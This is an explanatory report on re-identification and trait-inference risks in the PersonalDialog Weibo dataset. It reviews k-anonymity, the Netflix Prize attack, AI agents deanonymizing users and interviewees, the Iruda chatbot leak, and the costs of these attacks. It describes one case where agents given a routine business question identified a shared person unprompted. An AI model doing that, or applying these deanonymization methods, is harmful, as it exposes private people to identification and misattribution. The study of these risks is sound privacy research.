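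The other assumption is that the data holder can tell which attributes also appear elsewhere and should therefore be treated as quasi-identifiers. In PersonalDialog they all do, because the whole dataset came from public Weibo pages. An attacker can even search for the wording of the posts directly. If the posts count as quasi-identifiers, full *k*-anonymity would require *k* speakers to have written the same things.

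### Being unique is not the same as being identified

To name the person behind a record they have singled out, an attacker also needs auxiliary data that connects the same traits to a known person. Critics of re-identification research argue that such data is often missing.

Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA without their names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their zip code, gender and date of birth. Sweeney used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of these, or 42%. That share is well below both estimates of how many Americans are unique on the same three facts. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames and variants of first names as correct.

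Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but rejects the idea that it discredits removing identifiers in general, noting that the method works when other data, such as a voter list, is available. Draft guidelines on anonymization from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, also separate finding a unique record from identifying a person. When a record is unique in a dataset, the draft calls for a further test of whether someone could use it, possibly with linked data, to single out an actual individual (EDPB, 2026).

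A record can also be unique in a dataset without being unique in the population. The privacy researcher Desfontaines describes *k*-map, a variant of *k*-anonymity that counts matches in the larger group the attacker has to search. For PersonalDialog, that group is everyone on Weibo.

Suppose Weibo has 50 times as many users as the dataset, with the same mix of traits. A tag with ten holders in the dataset would have about 500 on Weibo, and a speaker with that tag would still have an 84% chance of being the only holder of their gender, age and province. About 42,000 Weibo users would have the pair of 1% tags, and about 15 of them would share the speaker's gender, age and province. A speaker with that pair is probably unique in the dataset but not on Weibo. This protects them from an attacker who starts with the record and looks for the account, but not from one who already knows they are in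 the dataset.

The need for auxiliary data protects people much less in PersonalDialog than in medical records. An attacker with hospital data has to find a separate source, such as a voter list, that covers the right people and records the same facts. For PersonalDialog, the auxiliary data is the public profile page, which shows the same traits next to a username.

Someone looking for a particular user's record can therefore search the dataset for the traits shown on that user's page. A match could reveal old replies that the user has since deleted from Weibo. Going from a record to an account takes more work, because the attacker has to collect and compare many profiles. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the difficulty depends on how many candidates there are and how likely the right person is to be among them. If the username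 is a pseudonym, the attacker still has to find the real name.

The match also depends on the profile staying the same. Suppose an attacker relies on a province and two tags, and each has an 80% chance of being unchanged since the builders collected it. All three will still match only about half the time. The attacker can accept a record that differs in one field, but this adds more people to the anonymity set.

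Changes in age are easier to allow for. As Sweeney pointed out in 2000, someone who gave their age on an unknown day of a known year could have been born in either of two years. This roughly doubles the number of people who could match.

If someone never updates their profile, it will keep matching the dataset even after its facts are out of date. The outdated facts mislead only an attacker who relies on what they know about the person's life, such as a colleague who knows the person moved to Shanghai while the profile still lists Fujian.

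Deleting or hiding a profile protects the user more, unless somebody has kept a copy of the page. But it can shift the risk to someone else. If two users had the same traits and the real speaker deleted their account, the other user would look like the only match, and the attacker would attribute the speaker's conversations to the wrong person.

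## How records and posts are linked to a named person

After singling out a record, an attacker still has to find the account it came from and then identify the person who runs that account. One sentence from a post can be enough to find the account.

### Searching for the exact words

The simplest method is to paste a sentence from a post into a search engine or the site's own search box. Researchers have measured how often this works by trying it on quotations in published studies. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don’t quote me*, examined 112 health papers that used Twitter data. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and the team found at least one of the people quoted in 68 of those (84%). *Reporting and discoverability of “Tweets” quoted in published scholarship* (2022) covers 2,667 tweets in 136 education papers. The researchers could identify the writers of about half the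 tweets, and at least one quoted writer in almost every paper.

Rewording a quotation helps hide its source only if the rewording is thorough. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, searched for phrases from 22 reports about Reddit and found original messages for all three that quoted word for word and for 11 of the 19 that claimed to reword. One of those 11 had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another had kept the unusual words, which are the easiest to search for. One team had tested its rewording by searching for it, and Reagle found none of that team's eight sources.

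PersonalDialog keeps the original wording of posts, so an attacker can search for its sentences in the same way. A search will fail if the post is no longer public or the search tool doesn't cover it. These studies tested Twitter and Reddit, so their success rates may not apply to Weibo.

A successful search leads to an account, which may not show a real name. Reagle did not try to name the Reddit users, but points out that finding an account could be the first step towards naming someone, because the account shows the person's other posts. It can also let someone contact the person. Fiesler and Proferes mention a journalist who searched for a tweet quoted in a study and contacted its writer, who had not known about the study.

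### The Netflix Prize attack

An attacker can also link two records that don't share a sentence, if they share enough facts. In October 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names and told the public that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the data, because the data was a sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

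*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) shows how an attacker can find a subscriber's record in a dataset of film ratings. The attacker knows roughly how the subscriber rated a few films and when. A program compares this information with every record in the dataset. For each film, it gives a record points for a similar rating and a similar date, then multiplies the points by 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.

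Some record will always have the highest score, even if the target isn't in the dataset, so the program accepts the best match only if its score beats the runner-up's by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. If it is 0.2 and the best score is 1.3, the program accepts the match if the runner-up scores 0.9 but not if it scores 1.1. To test this rule, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again. It usually reported no match.

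An attacker who knew eight dated ratings could single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were within three days. Without any dates, the attacker could single out 84% of subscribers from eight films outside the 500 most rated, even if two of the eight were wrong.

The researchers also tried the attack with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix record scored far above the second-best, by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidences. From one of the Netflix records, the researchers could guess the person's political and religious views, which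 the public ratings had not revealed.

Interest tags could play the same role in PersonalDialog. With this weighting, a tag with ten holders would count about five times as much as one with 84,700. The method also tolerates errors, so an outdated province would lower the score of the right profile without ruling it out. But it needs structured data. If someone posts that the ferry to work was late again, the method can't use that clue until somebody has turned it into a data field.

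### Linking people through ordinary text

Language models can now link posts to a named person. Lermen and colleagues built a system that does this in four stages. First, a model reads a person's posts and extracts a short profile of identifying facts, such as their profession, city and hobbies. A program then turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings have similar numbers, and searches for the candidates closest to the target. Next, a model reasons about this shortlist and picks the most likely candidate, or none. Finally, the system gives each guess a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

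**Precision** is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and **recall** is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, because the attacker makes fewer guesses.

To measure either of these, the researchers needed accounts whose correct matches they already knew. They looked for users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They deleted names, web links and usernames from the forum profiles but kept details such as institutions and interests, then tested whether the system could match each profile to the right LinkedIn page. For other tests, they split a Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match the two.

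In the most realistic test, an agent (a language model that can take steps such as web searches on its own) tried to name 338 Hacker News users from their profiles. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for the rest, for a recall of 67% at 90% precision.

The researchers also tested the attack in reverse, starting from a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account. They searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to use facts such as employers, cities and programming languages.

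| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning and calibration | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The search stage narrows down the candidates well but is bad at identifying the right one, so reasoning helps most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain. The older method's 0.1% is a harsh comparison, however, because that method reduced each person to a yes or no on 332 attributes, whereas the language model read a full summary.

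A larger pool of candidates gives only limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would still be about 45% with a million candidates, although nobody has tested this.

### How much a person has to write

The amount of overlapping information matters more. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum as one account and the rest as another. The matching system saw only which films people had discussed, when, and what they thought of them.

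| Films discussed in both accounts | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Recall for the whole group was only 8.5%, because nearly half of the users had just one film in common between their two accounts. Recall was much higher in another test that used everything people had written. The researchers divided users' Reddit comments into an earlier and a later period, with a one-year gap between them and at least 100 comments in each. Among 10,000 candidates, the system matched 67% of the earlier halves to the right later half at 90% precision. Someone who abandons an account and starts a new one may therefore still be recognizable, and if either account shows a real name, a correct match links that name to both.

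These results suggest that PersonalDialog's records are harder to link by this method than those in some smaller datasets. PersonalDialog averages fewer than seven utterances per speaker, compared with about 1,700 comments per user in PANDORA, and its Hugging Face version doesn't show which dialogues belong to the same person. This advantage disappears if an attacker finds a speaker's Weibo account by searching for one of their sentences, because the attacker can then read everything else the speaker has posted publicly.

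### Agents and the older attacks

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the original Netflix problem. For each of 1,000 subscribers drawn from the dataset, they gave the agent between two and eight of that person's ratings, with half of the ratings shifted by one star and the dates moved by up to 21 days. The agents had only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, while the older method used a specially designed formula.

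With just two films, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method. But that version of the older method accepted dates only up to 14 days apart, and the researchers had moved some dates further than that. When they allowed 21 days, which makes the comparison fairer, the older method found the right record 60.2% of the time. An agent running Claude 4.5 found it only 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples.

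When the attacker knew eight films, the older method found 98.8% of targets and GPT-5 found 99.0%. A language model adds almost nothing if the data is already in neat columns and the attacker knows enough. This test was also easier than a real attack, because every target was certain to be among the 1,000 candidates, and a correct answer was a record number, not a name.

Agents can go further with free text and web access. In 2006 the internet company AOL released a large collection of users' search histories without names. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had identified themselves directly, then selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. In 10 cases, an agent proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. The histories were not a random sample, so this rate can't be generalized to all AOL users.

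The team also tested the agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent identified one person. The researchers could confirm that it had correctly named a member because the conversations came from an internal group of at most 12 possible users.

Linkage can happen even when nobody intends it. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave agents two small invented tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. A researcher who asks an agent to compare a dialogue dataset with public profiles could therefore receive identities without asking for them.

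### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its chatbot had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Scientists gave 125 of the interviews. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists had discussed published work, and used a model with web search to look for it. Li judged the match very strong in six cases. Some of these people had described a thesis, which has only one author, whereas a match to a paper with several authors narrows the search to a short list of names.

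Linking an interview to a named scientist can do harm because some scientists expressed doubts about their own technical skills or criticized their colleagues. Other participants, from the general workforce, were assured in a script that their answers would not be "personally attributed to you". When Li contacted Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

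Other teams then tried to identify people in the same data. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers accepted nine after checking by hand. Ko and colleagues reported identifying six people, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li found, because neither team has published the names.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%. A match generally required the same person to come up in at least three of four separate attempts, with high confidence in at least two. This removes names that appear by chance, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Anthropic has not released the true identities, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of any of these attacks.

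Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people whose identities they knew. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and had linked to web pages about their work. A language model wrote each interview from the facts on those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers.

The five best systems named 47% to 48% of the people. The systems usually recognized the right person once a search result mentioned them, and failed mostly when no search did. Some models also named people from memory, without searching.

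Filtering by the systems' own confidence ratings made the attack more reliable. Between 18% and 45% of the names proposed by the six strongest systems were correct. When the researchers kept only names marked as high or very high confidence, this rose to between 89% and 97%.

On average across the systems, high-confidence guesses correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research area and publications are easy to look up and together point to one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. About half of the high-confidence guesses for actors were wrong, so the attack would have attributed those interviews to the wrong people.

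### When most targets have no match

In most of these tests, every target had a match among the candidates. A real attacker often can't count on this. The target may have no LinkedIn page, for instance, or may not be in the dataset. Any guess about such a person is wrong, so precision depends on π, the share of targets who have a match. Lermen and colleagues give this formula:

Precision(π) = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

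The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the attacker picks the wrong candidate for a target who has a match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often the attacker picks any candidate for a target who has no match.

Suppose that recall is 0.40, the false match rate is 0.03 and the false positive identification rate is 0.01. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.40/0.43, or 93%. If only one target in a hundred has a match and the attacker tries 10,000 people, the attacker correctly identifies 40 of the 100 with a match, gets 3 wrong, and wrongly names 99 of the 9,900 without one. Only 40 of the 142 guesses are right, so precision falls to 28%.

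| Share of targets with a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 50 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

For PersonalDialog, the share of searches that have a true match to find depends on where the attacker starts. Every speaker in the dataset had a Weibo account when the builders collected the data, so an attacker who starts with a record will usually be looking for an account that exists. An attacker who starts with a random Weibo user is less likely to have a matching record to find. If Weibo had 50 times as many users as the dataset, only one in 50 would have a record, and precision at these rates would be 43%.

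An attacker can compensate by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their Reddit attack would still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is much less certain than their other results. It requires no more than about one false alarm per million people without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such people. They must have seen no false alarms at that threshold, because even one would have implied a rate far too high. But they could also have seen none if the true rate were as high as 0.06%, and precision would then be less than 2%.

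### Whether the test users were easy to find

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page probably mention their city or employer more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, even after editing. Their agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit, naming 13 of 25 users of academic forums and 9 of 36 people who had asked for advice on their résumés. Many in the second group had posted only general comments about software engineering.

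Split accounts may be easier to match than accounts a person deliberately keeps separate, because two halves of one account are naturally similar, while a person with a secret second account may discuss other subjects there or write more carefully.

In reply, the researchers point out that they can't check a match for someone who has never revealed their identity, and that their methods worked in several settings. They also argue that the bias affects recall more than reliability. A well-calibrated attacker doesn't guess when the evidence is weak, so it should not name the wrong person more often for an average user than for a test user.

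This is a reasonable argument about the number of wrong guesses, but precision also depends on the number of right ones. If recall fell from 0.40 to 0.04 for people who are careful about what they post, while the false match rate stayed at 0.03, precision would drop from 93% to 57%, even with a match for every target.

Wen and Li also warn that their figures are not an estimate for the general population, because everyone in their artificial interviews had published personal details online. The 3.4% figure from real interviews is probably closer to what an attacker could expect with ordinary professionals. It may be too low, because it excludes correct names that failed the repeated checks and because the model used for that search was not among the five best systems in the later test.

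### What an attack costs

Even a low success rate matters if each attempt is cheap. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design and tune a formula for one dataset. The agents that Lermen and colleagues used cost between $1 and $4 per profile. All their experiments with web search cost less than $2,000 and produced 257 identifications that the researchers counted as correct, at less than $8 each. Li spent under $0.50 and about four minutes on each interview. In Wen and Li's tests, the five best systems averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. Two of the five have publicly available weights, so people can run them on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use.

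At $1 to $4 per person, trying to identify every speaker in PersonalDialog would cost between $8.5 million and $34 million, but trying to identify a thousand of them would cost only $1,000 to $4,000. An attacker can search the dataset for posts about an illness, a debt or a dispute with an employer, and try to identify only the people who wrote them.

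## How missing traits are inferred from what people write

A dataset builder can empty the gender field of every record and still leave clues to the speakers' gender in the text. In the PersonalDialog conversation about winter clothes, one speaker calls herself a tomboy, which shows that she is a woman. **Attribute inference** means working out an unstated trait from what a person writes or does. It produces a probable age, gender or home region, which an attacker can use to look for the person's name.

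Most clues to a person's gender are weaker than a word like "tomboy". Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that predicted traits from online activity. Accuracy for gender was often 80% or higher. Women tended to use more pronouns and emotion words, and men more numbers, technology words and names of sports teams. A program can add up these small differences across thousands of words, although no single word is proof. Most of the studies used English and treated gender as binary. One study that tested other languages reached 87% accuracy for Turkish tweets but only 63% for Japanese.

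### What PersonalDialog's own classifiers show

Zheng and colleagues tested whether their dialogues reflected the speakers' traits by training classifiers to predict those traits from the text alone.

| Trait | Possible answers | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 90.6% | 50% |
| Age | 4 birth decades | 78.3% | 25% |
| Location | 10 dialect regions | 62.0% | 10% |

The traits are therefore still detectable without the trait fields, at least in broad categories. But these figures don't show how well anyone could profile a single speaker, because each input combined 20 utterances from different speakers with the same label. The utterances were combined because one post often contains no sign of a trait.

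Pooling makes the task much easier. Suppose a single utterance points to the right gender 64% of the time. A majority vote over 21 independent utterances would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for a vote over seven. PersonalDialog averages fewer than seven utterances per speaker. One person's utterances are also less independent than those of 20 people. A woman who mostly writes about football could mislead the classifier repeatedly, but in a pooled input the other women's utterances would outweigh hers.

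Zheng and colleagues also balanced the test data by repeating examples of the rarer labels. In the real dataset the average age is 25, so few speakers were born in the 1970s. If they make up 2% of the total and the classifier's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong decades, only about 18% of the speakers it assigned to the 1970s would have been born then.

The same classifiers can pick out the sentences that reveal most. For a special test set, Zheng and colleagues put each of 50,000 replies into 1,000 random groups with 19 other replies from people who shared the trait, and averaged how confidently the classifier labelled those groups. Replies such as "I am a girl" raise the classifier's confidence for every group they join. A builder could use these scores to find text that reveals a blanked field.

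### Inferring one person's traits

Language models made it practical to profile individuals without first training a classifier. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first comprehensive test of this. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual manoeuvre.

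The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and read them to label eight traits, including age, location and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they felt quite certain about. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these labels. The match rate was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%.

GPT-4's score measures its agreement with human readers, who could be wrong. It also leaves out every trait the readers couldn't work out. They were sure of only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 people), even though they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The result shows that when an attentive reader can infer a trait, GPT-4 usually can too, at about a hundredth of the cost.

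Staab and colleagues then ran a commercial tool that masked places, ages, dates, numbers and organizations. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the traits that were easiest to infer from the text, but only from 69% to 62% for the small group that were hardest. Masking removes what people state outright but leaves the slang, habits and local knowledge that a model can reason from.

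In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) present AutoProfiler, a system that uses four agents to infer personal traits from posts. One plans the search, one fetches posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions. They tested it on the masked tweets of public figures, academics and doctoral students. Between 82% and 91% of the inferred traits were correct, depending on the model and the group. With GPT-4, each profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds.

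That accuracy covers only the claims AutoProfiler made, so it doesn't show how many traits the system missed. For public figures, a second copy of GPT-4 judged the claims from its own knowledge, which is a weak check. The researchers compared the academics' profiles with their web pages by hand, and accuracy for them was about the same or slightly higher. (The 85% to 92% sometimes quoted for AutoProfiler is the share of public figures that GPT-4 could name from profiles built with five of the six models.)

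Du and colleagues also profiled 250 Reddit users whose true traits they didn't know. Users who revealed more sensitive matters, such as illness or family trouble, tended to reveal fewer details that could identify them, which suggests that many people take some care over what they disclose.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether a trait removed from a profile can be inferred from the person's writing. The researchers took 208 Reddit users from the PANDORA dataset who had stated their age and sex in their flairs, and removed comments flagged as stating either directly. GPT-4o then read each person's remaining comments in a single prompt and got 92.1% of the traits right, although seven users had written too much for it to process. AutoProfiler got only 57% right, mainly because it failed to finish for 64 users with long histories.

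These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the users supplied the labels themselves. But the scoring was lenient about age, accepting a close number or a range that included the right one. The users had also written an average of 450 comments each, far more than a typical PersonalDialog speaker. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and newer models may need less text.

Khan and colleagues built their own system, GraphProfiler, to trace each guess back to particular posts. It was less accurate, at 84.6%, but it typically cited only about 3% of a person's posts. The researchers selected 30 users whose traits it had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. Its guesses were still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of random posts. People reveal the same trait in many posts, so deleting the most obvious clues often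 leaves others.

Traits are also harder to infer when the attacker needs a more precise answer. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that several models, given 50 tweets per person, were considerably less accurate at inferring the writer's occupation when the job categories were narrower.

Writers can't easily protect themselves by being careful about what they write. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) showed text snippets to 240 people in the United States and asked them what a model could infer from each. The participants' answers were only a little better than chance.

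### What other people's messages reveal

Even someone who writes carefully can't control what other people's replies reveal about them. In the PersonalDialog conversation, the man calls the woman his only "faerie" and himself her elder brother, which suggests her gender and that she is younger than he is. Both clues would remain if a dataset builder blanked her profile but kept the dialogue.

In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) tested whether a person's traits can be inferred from the messages other people send them. They studied Twitter users who had each received at least 100 public messages. Some messages contained plain clues, such as "bro" or "ladies", while others differed only in topic or tone. For gender, a classifier that read the incoming messages had an F1 score of 77.6, compared with 70.4 for one that read people's own tweets.

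That comparison makes the incoming messages look somewhat more informative than they were, because always guessing the more common gender would have scored 68.4. The classifier had barely learned anything about gender from people's own tweets. Their own tweets were better for predicting age, with a typical error of about 4.1 years compared with 5.4 for incoming messages. Incoming messages revealed almost nothing about extroversion, scoring 79.1 compared with 78.7 for a constant guess.

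Most of the gain came from the first few correspondents, with little more after 20. Jurgens and colleagues also simulated users who tried to hide their gender by finding new contacts. The classifier did no better than chance only after users added 80% more contacts who wrote to them as if to someone of the other gender, which few people could arrange.

In *Recipient Profiling* (2024), Bórquez, Keller and colleagues predicted the recipient's gender from telephone conversations, film dialogue and journalists' questions to tennis players. Their models beat chance on all three. But models trained on one collection and tested on another were usually between 51% and 58% accurate, where chance is 50%. They had mostly learned how people talk in one setting. The team didn't check whether the predictions depended on explicit clues such as "sir" and "madam", which a developer could mask, or on subtler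 ones.

### Personality is harder to infer

A personality label is itself an estimate, unlike age or birthplace. Psychologists mostly use the Big Five, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people into 16 types using four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert. It is popular online, but many psychologists doubt its validity.

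Personality prediction became widely known through Facebook Likes. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed that the pages people had Liked could predict private traits, including personality. The method later became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, which used data from about 87 million Facebook accounts without their owners' explicit consent. PersonalDialog's interest tags resemble Likes, since both list things a person has chosen to be associated with.

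Predictions from text are still weak. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred Big Five scores from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. At 0.3, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a person whom the model places in the more extraverted half belongs there about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This accuracy may help an advertiser choosing among millions of people, but it is little evidence about any one of them.

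Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews with 555 adults, most of whom had also completed a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation for any of the five traits was 0.25. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. None of the models gave consistently reliable answers.

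Stronger models may do better, and some of the error comes from the test scores, because a ten-question test measures personality only roughly. If 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, even perfect predictions of personality would correlate with the scores at only √0.7, or about 0.84. This is still far above 0.25, so error in the test would explain only part of the shortfall.

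Personality labels in social media datasets are less reliable. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) points out that most of these datasets use MBTI types that people gave themselves, often without taking an official test. *Who Are You Behind the Screen?* (2025) reports that researchers who re-examined such data judged about 30% of the labels to be wrong.

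People who post their MBTI type are also an unusual group. In a training set drawn from PANDORA, *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024) counts 4,278 introverts and 1,162 extraverts. On another MBTI scale, 4,830 people preferred "intuition" and 610 "sensing". A program that always answered "intuition" would be right for 89% of them. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show that a model can judge the personality of an ordinary user.

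### How a wrong guess can do harm

An incorrect inference can harm someone as much as a correct one if other people act on it. Di Cursi and colleagues warn against using personality predictions in hiring, health care and justice. An employer, for example, might reject an applicant because of a trait the applicant doesn't have. The person may never learn about the guess and so have no chance to correct it.

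Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. A model that assumes nurses are women will often be right, but it will be wrong about every male nurse. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a test for such reasoning. A model receives three facts about a user, writes something personalized, and then sorts its own claims into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. For rare traits, such as an uncommon illness, most of the people a model flags may not have the trait, as with the speakers born in the 1970s.

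Asking a model again doesn't reveal that its personality scores are wrong. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, one model gave almost the same scores in three separate runs, even though they matched people's own answers poorly. A user could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

The risk grows when someone stores a guess as data. For example, *AI-human hybrid conversations* relied on genders predicted from what PANDORA's users wrote in its study of online discussion. This can be reasonable for averages over thousands of people. But if someone building a dataset fills an empty field with a prediction and doesn't mark it as one, people who later use the dataset can't tell it from something the person said.

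### What emptying a field achieves

Blanking the profile fields does make an attacker less certain of users' traits. With the original fields, anyone can list every 14-year-old girl in a given province with one line of code. Without them, the attacker has to run a model over the text and accept its errors. If PersonalDialog's classifiers worked as well on individuals as on pooled text, and their errors were unrelated, they would get gender, birth decade and dialect region all correct only 44% of the time. Even a correct result would give the attacker a birth decade instead of an exact age.

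Cost is a smaller obstacle. PersonalDialog's utterances total about 526 million words. AutoProfiler processed roughly that much text from 5,800 Twitter accounts for about $3,400, although the instructions sent with each request would add to the cost. The speakers are protected mainly because most of them wrote so little, so blanking works best for someone with a few short replies in the dataset and much less well for someone whose whole posting history an attacker can find.

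## What a trained model can reveal about the people in its data

Someone without access to a dataset can still learn about the people in it by talking to a chatbot built from it. The simplest chatbots reply with messages that real people wrote, unchanged. Most current ones compose new text, but they can repeat passages from their training data. The strongest models can also identify the author of a text that wasn't in their training data, because that data included so much of the person's other writing.

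### A chatbot that sent real people's messages

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, ran two apps called Text At and Science of Love. Users submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, a South Korean messaging app, and Science of Love gave them dating advice. In December 2020 the company launched Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that Iruda then began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the apps.

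South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained the algorithms of its chatbot, Iruda, on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The regulator also found that the company had put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database, and that Iruda answered by selecting one of these and sending it. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) describes the same mechanism. Iruda could therefore reveal an address without having memorized it, by sending a stranger a message that someone had written to a friend or partner.

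The company said it had removed names, email addresses, and all digits and English letters, according to Asia Economy's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*. But the regulator found that it had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers or addresses before training the algorithms. Even if the company filtered the response database as it described, names and places written in Korean script could have slipped through, as they could in PersonalDialog, whose builders also removed numbers. With 100 million stored messages, a filter that missed an identifying detail in one message per 100,000 would leave 1,000 such messages for the chatbot to send.

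Iruda drew on private chats, so it exposed things that no outsider could have read before. The other person in each chat may never have used either app. A chatbot that retrieved its replies from PersonalDialog would send only what people had already posted publicly, but its users could trace those replies more easily by searching Weibo for the exact sentence.

Scatter Lab had exposed some messages more directly by posting 1,431 KakaoTalk messages with AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and showed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Future of Privacy Forum says the locations excluded districts and neighbourhoods, but Jo says they included them in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The difference matters because far fewer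 people share a first name and a neighbourhood than a first name and a city. The company apologized, and Asia Economy reported that it had made the GitHub page private.

### The penalty and the lawsuit

In April 2021 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that users could not have expected this to mean a chatbot that used their messages. It also found that the company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent and had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

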